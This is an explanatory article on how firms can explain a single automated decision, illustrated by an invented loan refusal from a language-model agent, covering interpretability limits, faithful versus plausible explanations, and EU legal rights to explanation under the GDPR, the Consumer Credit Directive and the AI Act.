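# Explaining an individual automated decision to auditors when the model's weights cannot be interpreted

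## What does explaining one automated decision involve?

Explaining an automated decision means saying why a computer system treated a particular case as it did. Lenders, employers, insurers and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) models to make or prepare such decisions, and they have to answer for the results to the people affected, auditors, public authorities and sometimes a court. Anyone can look up what counted in a simple scoring formula and by how much, but people can't read the reasons for a decision from the billions of numbers that make up a large modern model, so the explanation has to come from other evidence.

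In an invented case, an applicant asks a lender for 12,000 euros. The lender uses an agent that runs on a language model, an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and produces text. The agent reads the application, retrieves the applicant's bank statements and a letter from their employer, and returns a risk rating of 60. The lender declines any application rated above 45, so it refuses this one, and the applicant complains. An internal auditor reviews the complaint and asks the manager in charge of lending why the lender refused.

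Part of the decision is easy to explain. The rating was 60, and people at the firm had set the limit at 45. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system usually includes, besides its model, business rules and other decision logic that connect the model's predictions to actions. The manager can read those rules, but it is harder to explain why the rating was 60 rather than 40.

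### Four questions in one "why"

The auditor's "why" can mean at least four things. Here they are with the sort of answer that would settle each one for this applicant (the details are as invented as the rest of the case):

- What happened? On 3 March the agent fetched three months of bank statements and the employer's letter and returned a rating of 60, and the lending software then sent a refusal.
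- Which facts mattered? The letter describes a contract that ends in four months, and with a permanent contract and everything else the same, the rating would have been 41.
- Was the decision justified? The firm's credit policy allows it to consider the length of a contract, the limit of 45 fits the losses the firm can bear, and the letter was genuine and up to date.
- What computation produced it? The end date in the letter set off particular patterns inside the model, and these made "60" the likeliest piece of text for it to write next.

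Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A complete log of the agent's steps does not show whether the letter made any difference. An auditor might find that the contract's end date raised the rating, but that the letter belonged to a different person with the same name. The auditor would then know which fact mattered and that the decision was wrong. A firm might also be able to defend refusing a loan because the applicant could not afford it, even though the postcode led the model to refuse it.

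*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanation from justification. An explanation describes what actually happened in the decision process, while a justification gives reasons meant to make the outcome acceptable. A lender that tells an applicant their income falls below the threshold has explained the refusal, but the applicant may still ask who set the threshold and why there. The paper also warns that a justification can hide the real reason. In its example, a company's software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood, and the company says it hires locally to support the local economy.

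A case study of French university admissions shows that explanations can fail to answer the questions people ask. Heads of popular programmes receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, and they send standard replies. The official help mostly explains how the matching algorithm works, but rejected students with good grades want to know why their grades were not enough.

*All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest it better than seeing the algorithm's inner workings does. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) makes the milder claim that people need justifications in addition to descriptions. This seems right for the applicant. An auditor also needs the explanation, because there can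 be a good reason to refuse the loan even when the postcode was a forbidden cause of the refusal, and only the explanation would reveal that.

### Models, agents and the firms behind them

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2020) describes how each unit receives signals from the previous layer, gives each signal more or less importance, adds them up, and sends its own signal if the sum crosses a threshold. The weights are the numbers that set the importance of each connection. Training adjusts them in small steps over many examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. The signals are called activations, and the model computes them afresh for each input. The model therefore uses the same weights for every applicant, but the activations behind this rating of 60 are specific to this application.

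The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. In the loan case, the agent is the language model plus the software it uses to fetch documents. An explanation of the refusal has to cover how the agent fetched the documents as well, because the model can only rate what the agent gives it.

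Two organisations are usually involved in such a system. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines the provider as the body that develops an AI system or model and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer as the body that uses a system under its own authority. Here the lender is the deployer, and the company that trained the language model is that model's provider. A lender that builds its own agent on a bought-in model fits both definitions. The split matters because the manager who has to explain the refusal often knows little about the model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used because it came from third parties.

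### One case or the whole system

A firm can explain how its system works in general without explaining any single decision. Mostowy distinguishes the general account, which European data protection law requires firms to give authorities and auditors in advance, from an account of one decision given afterwards. He begins with an Uber driver who lost his job after two years of good ratings, when the company's software flagged him. Uber told him only that he was accused of "fraudulent activities". A description of how Uber detects fraud would not have helped him much, because he needed to know what he had supposedly done.

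Researchers call an explanation of a model's general behavior global and an explanation of an individual decision local. In a hypothetical credit model from Tajouri and colleagues, recent defaults influence the score most on average, ahead of income and employment. An applicant who has never defaulted learns little from this global explanation about why they were refused.

General evidence is still useful because some kinds of discrimination show up only across thousands of decisions, for instance when a lender approves more men than women with the same finances. But a statistical pattern cannot settle who was at fault in one particular case, as Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, an early attempt to say what the law needs from an explanation of an AI decision.

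### An early legal answer

A working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wrote the paper. The group defined an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. To be useful, an explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input determined or influenced the result. It should therefore answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. For the loan, the auditor might ask whether the contract's end date was among the main factors, whether a permanent contract would have brought the rating under 45, and why a colleague on the same salary got the money.

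Explanations take time and effort, and the group noted that society does not demand them for everything. The group found that when society does demand one, three conditions usually hold: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, there is something to gain from finding an error, and there is some reason to suspect one. The refused loan clearly meets the first two. It meets the third if the complaint gives a reason to suspect an error, such as a refusal based on an outdated letter. Practice varies even when all three conditions hold, since an American judge must explain a criminal sentence but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness.

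The group was optimistic about AI because, it argued, a legal explanation does not require tracing bits through a system, just as it does not require tracing signals through a human decision-maker's neurons. An examiner can change one input and see whether the output changes. If a lender's system gives a different answer when only the applicant's race changes, that may be all the explanation the law requires. The group recommended holding AI systems, for now, to the same standard of explanation as people.

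The paper attaches conditions to this. A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis months later, even if memory is unreliable, but an AI system keeps no information about a decision unless its designers arrange for it. The method also works best when everyone knows in advance which factors to ask about, because nobody can test for the influence of age, for example, if the data never included it.

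The paper treats a system as something that takes an input and returns a prediction, but the loan agent gathers part of its input itself, which makes its decision harder to explain. If an examiner changes the application, the agent could fetch different documents, so several inputs would change at once. The employer's letter is also ordinary prose, so someone has to decide which parts of it count as factors.

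### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the manager tells the auditor that the system turned the applicant down because of "unstable employment", that explanation may be false even though it sounds sensible. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites employment stability when the model never used it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on software that processes language, provides the standard terms. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper describes a system with a separate component that learns from examples to write explanations of a model's decisions. This component can become very convincing without any guarantee that its explanations match what the model did. The paper suggests that a plausible but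 unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences follow, as when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The lender's more mundane danger is that the auditor accepts "unstable employment" and closes the complaint, and if the agent had actually mixed up two people's bank statements, it will make the same mistake again.

People call an explanation "faithful" if it matches the system's outputs or, in a stronger sense, if it also identifies the factors the system used. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the explanation as a simple rule that makes its own prediction, separate from the system. The rule is locally faithful if its prediction matches the system's output for this applicant and continues to match under small changes to the applicant's data. Anyone who can run the system can measure this. But a rule can match the outputs while relying on a different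 factor. If all the short contracts in the test cases come from one employer, a rule about contract length can agree with a model that relies on the employer's name.

The stronger sense requires the explanation to match the process itself, which no one can observe directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, researchers therefore rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model. An auditor who is told that an explanation is faithful would do well to ask which test it passed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, also recommends treating the agent's own account as a claim to test against the records.

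Even a faithful explanation can mislead by what it leaves out. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank truthfully tells a woman who was refused a loan that a higher income, a longer time in the job and a smaller loan would have led to approval. It does not tell her that the same application from a man would also have been approved.

### Who asks, and what for

An auditor, in the broad sense used here, is anyone with the authority to check a decision on behalf of others. Auditors in different jobs want different things from an explanation, and so does the applicant.

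| Who asks | Position | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The person the firm refused | Contest the refusal, or change something and apply again |
| Internal auditor | Works for the lender, outside the lending department | Test whether the firm's controls worked |
| Model validator | A specialist independent of the model's developers | Judge whether the model is sound and suits its purpose |
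| Outside auditor | An independent firm | Report on whether the lender follows the relevant standards |
| Supervisor | A public authority | Check compliance with the law and with supervisory rules |
| Court, with its expert | Hears a dispute between the parties | Assign liability |

The applicant needs a reason specific enough to dispute, such as "Your contract ends in four months", which they can correct if the employer has since renewed it. They can't do that with a statement that the risk was too high. A short explanation is often enough, and too much detail may obscure the reason.

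The internal auditor cares less about this one loan than about the wider problems it reveals. If the agent used an outdated letter, the auditor wants to know which check should have caught it and how many other files have the same fault. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that internal audit's role under model risk guidelines is generally only to assess whether the firm's system for managing that risk works. Validators are mainly responsible for judging the model itself. An internal auditor may therefore have to rely on a validator's report to learn which facts mattered, and that report will normally describe the model in general, not this applicant's case.

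Supervisors want more technical detail than customers do, in a form they can check against rules. Their interests can conflict with the firm's. Martens and colleagues note that an explanation such as "you would have got the loan with an income above 3,000 dollars" reveals the bank's threshold. This gives the bank a reason to be vague with customers, but not a good reason to be vague with its supervisor.

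For a court, the central issue is who is responsible for the harm. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says an investigator must establish what an agent did, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. It treats the agent's actions, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, as the relevant evidence, rather than every internal state of the model. In the loan case, responsibility could lie with the provider that trained the model, with the lender's staff who wrote the agent's instructions or chose the limit of 45, or with an employer who sent the wrong letter. The records would show the wrong letter but might not show a flaw in the model.

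## Why can a manager not read the reasons in the weights?

Suppose the lender had used a points-based scorecard instead of an agent. In this invented scorecard, every applicant starts with 10 risk points. A contract that ends within six months adds 19, a missed payment in the past two years adds 15, and a loan of more than four months' income adds 16. All three apply to this applicant, so the total is 60. With a permanent contract, the total would be 41, under the lender's limit of 45.

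These numbers are the scorecard's weights. Each one belongs to a named fact, so the manager can give the weights to the auditor as reasons. For example, the manager can say that the short contract added 19 points and that the lender would have approved the loan without them. The auditor can then use the lender's past losses to judge whether 19 points is too many for a short contract.

A language model also has weights and works largely by multiplying and adding, but its weights do not correspond to facts about applicants. A manager who opened the file would find a very long list of numbers such as 0.0132 and −0.0078, labeled only by their position in the network.

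### From the application to the rating

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey research on the internals of neural networks and set out how a transformer computes. The transformer is the design behind most current language models, and it turns the loan file into a rating in four steps:

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The contract ends on 30 June" might become seven tokens, and the whole file, with the bank statements and the agent's instructions, might come to 3,000.
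2. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that it looks up in a table. At this point the word "ends" has the same vector in an employer's letter as in a film review.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called attention works out how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The vector for "June" can then reflect that this is the end of a contract. After that, a small network of units transforms each token's vector separately.
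4. From the last token's vector, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one of them at random according to those probabilities.

Each layer adds its results to the vector it received:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's result + the small network's result

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. This sum is a little like a scorecard, and Barez and colleagues note that it helps researchers separate the contributions of different parts. But each layer works on what the earlier layers produced, so the contributions depend on one another. A short contract adds 19 points on the scorecard whatever else is in the file, while the effect of "30 June" in the model can change with any other sentence in the letter.

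The result of the last step is usually written as *P*(next token | all tokens so far), which *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) uses to describe how these models work. For the loan file, the model might give "60" a probability of 50 per cent, "55" 30 per cent and "40" 5 per cent, with the rest spread over other tokens. About one run in twenty would then return 40, and the lender would approve the loan. Chance may therefore be part of the reason the rating was 60 rather than 40. The lender can remove this randomness by setting the software to always take the most likely token, but the manager would still have to explain why "60" was the most likely.

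The model writes longer text by adding each chosen token to the input and computing the next one. The agent repeats this process for everything it writes, including its requests for documents.

### Same weights, different activations

The weights include the table of vectors and the numbers that control attention, the small networks and the final probabilities. The model uses the same weights for this applicant, for the colleague who got the loan, and for another of the provider's customers who wants a recipe translated.

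A unit might have two incoming connections, with weights 0.8 and −0.5. For this applicant the incoming signals are 3 and 2, so the unit computes 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.4 and passes that on. For the colleague the signals are 1 and 2, which gives −0.2. This is below the unit's threshold of zero, so it passes on 0. The outputs 1.4 and 0 are the unit's activations for the two applicants.

A scorecard's weights, like a language model's, are the same for every applicant, but the manager can see by eye which rows apply to a particular one. With a language model, the manager would have to look at the activations, which the software normally discards after finishing the answer to free memory for the next request. Anyone with the weights and the exact input can recompute the activations, at least approximately, so a missing log of the input does more harm than the loss of the activations.

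Storing the activations would not give the manager a readable explanation either. A model with 70 billion weights may have 80 layers and pass 8,192 numbers per token from each layer to the next. For a file of 3,000 tokens, that is about two billion numbers, not counting the intermediate results inside the layers.

### Seventy billion numbers

A person reading one weight per second nonstop would need about 2,200 years to read 70 billion weights. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, puts state-of-the-art models at hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Reading a trillion would take almost 32,000 years.

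A manager cannot follow the calculation by hand either. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, and each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. With 70 billion weights, that makes about 140 billion operations per token and 420 trillion for the whole loan file. Many current models do less arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of many small networks, called experts. Barez and colleagues mention designs with 8 experts in a layer and others with 256 or more. Using experts complicates the explanation because different tokens in the same letter can pass through different weights.

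Nobody can search a language model's weights for "contract length", because no weight carries that label. A scorecard with 70 billion rows would take as long to read as the weights, 2,200 years, but its size would be manageable because every row would be a reason and a computer could quickly pick out the rows that applied to this applicant.

### Why patience would not help

Training leaves the weights unlabeled because, as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

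A language model first learns by predicting the next token in existing texts. Suppose one of these texts contains the words "the borrower missed the March payment", and the model gave "payment" a low probability. A formula called the loss function turns this error into a number, and the learning algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The algorithm then repeats this process on other texts. In later stages, developers typically also reward answers that people prefer. Nobody writes down a reason for any of these shifts, and the final value of each weight results from a vast number of them, from texts on unrelated subjects.

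A complete record of training might not help a manager much. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) compares training with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, much as a slight nudge can determine which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down. Each adjustment also affects the next, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Even a network's designers, with full access to the process, may not understand how it learned. Stein and Raidl discuss the learning process rather than single decisions, and conclude only that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove.

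Training also does not determine which method a model uses to get its answers right. *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes a well-known case in which image models mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on valid patterns and the other on a shortcut. Good results on past loans would therefore not show whether the lender's model relies on a shortcut such as the employer's name.

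Whole neurons, or units, can be as hard for an auditor to interpret as single weights, because researchers have found that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. If one neuron responded to both contract dates and football scores, its activity would not show which of the two had mattered. A neuron that stood for one thing would be easier to interpret. In an example from the survey, a neuron is strongly active at the word "blue" and almost inactive otherwise, and changing its activity makes the model more or less likely to write about blue things, so it could reasonably be called the neuron for "blue".

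One explanation for this is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons, so that the patterns overlap. A toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. The model can't reserve a neuron for each concept, but it can place the three concepts at equal angles, like the spokes of a wheel:

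| What the file contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary contract | 1 | 0 |
| A missed payment | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A recent change of address | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A temporary contract and a missed payment | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron helps represent more than one concept, so neither can be read alone. A later layer can still detect a missed payment by multiplying neuron 1 by −0.5, multiplying neuron 2 by 0.87 and adding the results. The sum is about 1 if the file contains only a missed payment, and −0.5 if it contains only one of the other two facts. If the file contains both a missed payment and a temporary contract, the sum drops to 0.5, which is still positive.

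Because the patterns overlap, they cancel out when all three facts are present, and the activations are the same as for a file that contains none of them. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they can hold a great many patterns that interfere with one another only slightly.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Either way, the auditor faces the same practical difficulty, because single neurons are often unreadable and someone has to find the patterns first. People may also have no word for what some of these patterns represent.

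### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

Many managers don't have access to the weights, because their firm uses the model through the provider's interface. The agent sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. Barez and colleagues note that outsiders who use a model this way often cannot see or change its activations.

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical expertise, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. All three affect the manager. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) builds on her argument that different forms of opacity need different remedies.

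When a model's workings are hidden because its owner keeps them secret, disclosure can solve the problem. Rost's example is COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Anyone with statistical training could assess its method, but the company that sells it treats the method as a trade secret. In the loan case, the provider may keep the weights and the details of the training data secret. The lender could avoid part of this problem by switching to a model with public weights.

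The lender may be responsible for some of the secrecy. Whatever model it uses, it can show the auditor the agent's instructions and the limit of 45. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that people often overstate technical opacity, and that firms can use claims about trade secrets to hide bias or poor decisions. They write that even when nobody can follow an algorithm's workings, a firm can disclose its error rates, the characteristics of its training data and the main design choices. These disclosures would not explain the applicant's refusal, but unreadable weights are still a poor reason to leave most of an auditor's questions unanswered.

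Training and recruitment can fix a lack of expertise. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of language models in emergencies, observes that people who sell such software do not necessarily understand how it works. Engineers who know how to use a model's interface may have no training in the technology behind it. The lender's manager is an expert in lending, but that knowledge is hard to apply here. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors cannot check a system's reasoning against what they know. A specialist could at least tell the manager how the model arrives at its probabilities and which tests are worth running.

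The opacity that comes from scale would remain even if the lender had the weights and employed the people who built the model. Burrell's account of this opacity includes both the large number of weights and a mismatch between the way these models calculate and the way people reason. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets her account beside the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between proprietary models, which are black boxes to people without access, and sufficiently complex models, which are black boxes to everyone. The provider's researchers can inspect every number in the model and still be unable to tell why it rated this applicant at 60.

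Researchers disagree about whether models' weights will remain uninterpretable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls language models opaque in principle as well as in practice. Barez and colleagues describe the obstacles as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". "In principle" seems too strong, because researchers with access to a model can record any activation, change it and see how the output changes. They have already worked out parts of some models this way.

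### What researchers can read today

Researchers now use software to search a model's activations for features, which are patterns they can link to a concept. According to the survey, they have extracted millions of features, many of which are easier to interpret than single neurons. They have also identified circuits for narrow tasks such as comparing two numbers.

Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one particular token. They can be applied to the rating if "60" is a single token, but the agent wrote many tokens before it, including when it chose which documents to fetch. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is much harder to trace, according to the survey. Preparing one of the leading methods for a model with nine billion weights can also take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the survey describes the same work on the largest models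 as intractable for now.

Researchers may also find a convincing mechanism and miss others that contribute to the same result. The survey gives the example of neural networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of mathematics. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the method these networks had learned. A year later Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. These networks performed a single, precisely defined kind of calculation, whereas the lender's model has to interpret bank statements and an employer's letter.

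## What must be explained by law, and to whom?

The lender cannot refuse to explain its decision just because nobody can read the model's weights. European data protection law entitles the applicant to an explanation, and two newer EU laws add further rights. US lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit. US and Canadian bank supervisors also expect firms to account to them for the models they use. These rules differ in who receives the explanation and how detailed it must be.

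### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, found that she was not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), now the leading judgment on what people can learn about an automated decision.

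The customer, called CK in the judgment, relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

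It had told her a score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in working it out. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not enable CK to understand how the company had arrived at its prediction about her. A simplified, invented formula shows why. If the company had used only her age, sex and address, equal weighting would mean:

score = (points for age + points for sex + points for address) ÷ 3

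CK would know that each fact counted for a third, but not how many points her address had earned her or how many a different address would have earned.

The score and other information she received also contradicted the refusal. They suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month.

CK had won, but the company told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the company still owed her. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

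- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for instance, if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points)

The expert also wanted the company to let CK check the answer by giving her a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after her own, all calculated under the same rule. CK could then have seen whether people with similar data had received similar scores.

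This list suits a scorecard well. For the loan agent, the lender could hand over the personal data, but the formula would consist of billions of weights. The lender could not supply points for each factor or a table of intervals, because a language model contains neither.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much explanation the GDPR requires. The Court answered on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

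Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions such a right, but recitals are introductory passages that are not binding by themselves. The Court derived the right from the purpose of the binding articles. Article 22(3) lets people contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

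The Court ruled that a company does not meet its duty by sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. A lender that obtained its model's weights and sent them to the applicant would fail for the same reason.

The person has to be able to understand which of their personal data went into the decision, however complicated the processing was. In the loan example, the lender has to name the bank statements and the employer's letter, and give some explanation of how they led to the refusal.

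The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In such a counterfactual explanation, the lender could tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with a permanent contract. But the Court left the assessment to the Vienna court, so a company can't assume that a counterfactual will always be enough.

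The words "actually applied" also mean that the lender cannot satisfy the law with a plausible but false explanation. The Court applied this to the contradiction in CK's case. If the company's real profile of her differed from the result it had sent her, it had to explain how it had arrived at the real one. Similarly, "unstable employment" would not be a lawful answer if the agent had mixed up two people's bank statements. The judgment gives no test for telling a true explanation from a false one when nobody can read the model.

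### Trade secrets

The Court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to see other people's scores. It pointed out that the ordinary right of access already lets people check that a company's data about them are correct. Checking the rest of the explanation is harder because the evidence may include trade secrets or other people's personal data.

A company that makes such a claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

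An official may therefore see evidence that the applicant never sees. The GDPR also gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their work. The lender can argue that its limit of 45 or its instructions to the agent are confidential and should be kept from the applicant, but it has to show them to the authority.

### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator turned CK down, but the company that had scored her had the duty to explain. This division of responsibility follows an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding*, case C-634/21, of 7 December 2023. The Court of Justice had paused CK's case to wait for that judgment.

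A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked SCHUFA for details. The agency told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If the score was only preparation, the agency had made no decision and owed no explanation under these rules, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court saw that this would leave a gap in people's protection and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when concluding, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court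 that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The lender in the loan case uses its own agent to refuse applications automatically, so it has clearly made an automated decision. If it instead bought the rating from another firm and had a loan officer sign each refusal, the rating firm would still owe the applicant an explanation when the officer almost always followed the rating. If the officer seriously weighed the rating against other evidence and often departed from it, Article 22 might not apply. The Court gave no percentage to separate these two cases.

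### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, and member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) gives consumers rights against the lender whenever its assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the sole basis of the decision.

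The applicant can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The applicant can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

This is simpler for an applicant than the position after *SCHUFA*, because the lender must provide the explanation even if another company supplied the score. The lender will therefore need a contract that requires its supplier to help. The reference to risks is also unusual. A lender that uses a language model might have to say, for example, that the model can misread a letter or return a different rating on a second run.

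### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk AI systems a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

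The right depends on a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses of AI in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out point 5(b), which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. The loan agent evaluates creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes the systems in point 2, which concerns critical infrastructure.

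Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even when a human makes the final choice. Recital 171 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describes decisions based "mainly" on the output. A refusal by a loan officer who considered the agent's rating alongside other documents could therefore qualify.

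Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. When a lender automatically refuses a consumer loan, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive probably cover most of what the applicant could ask for. Article 86 should matter more in fields such as recruitment, where no directive gives a rejected candidate an equivalent right and a manager often makes the final choice.

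The article does not define the "main elements" of a decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes a demanding reading under which the deployer would disclose the system's purpose, the specific personal data, the other inputs, and how the system used this information to reach the outcome, so that consumers can recognise a violation of their rights. A lender could argue for much less, such as one sentence on the rating and another on the short contract. No court has yet settled the point.

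### When do these rules apply?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026, but not Article 86. It keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. For the systems in Annex III, it moves only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027, apart from one paragraph on guidelines. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the main duties of providers and deployers. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

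The regulation neither amends nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, going by the wording of the official text.

There is a serious argument against relying on Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed rules. Article 6 also lets a provider show that a listed system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the category. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right to an explanation does not yet apply to any system. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the postponed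 parts in detail and does not include Article 86, but it does not address this argument.

Another provision could delay the right for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly. Operators include deployers, so on a literal reading a lender that starts using its agent before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design would owe no explanation under Article 86, even in 2029. The regulation's recital on the subject mainly concerns providers' obligations and the certification of their products, which leaves some room to argue that the provision does not limit the public's right to an explanation. Public authorities must bring their systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

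For now, an applicant has a much safer claim under the GDPR than under Article 86 of the AI Act. A lender that prepares a good answer to a GDPR claim will also have most of what it needs to answer one under Article 86.

### What the provider has to document

Article 86 concerns the explanation of one decision to one person. Under the Act's other main explanation requirement, a provider must draw up technical documentation covering a high-risk system as a whole before putting it on the market. National authorities and notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess whether products comply with EU rules, use this documentation to check the system.

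*Annex IV*, as the European Commission publishes it, sets the minimum contents. Several items bear on explanation:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions
- the goal that the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
- the testing procedures, with signed and dated reports and measures of accuracy and of possible discrimination
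- the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs

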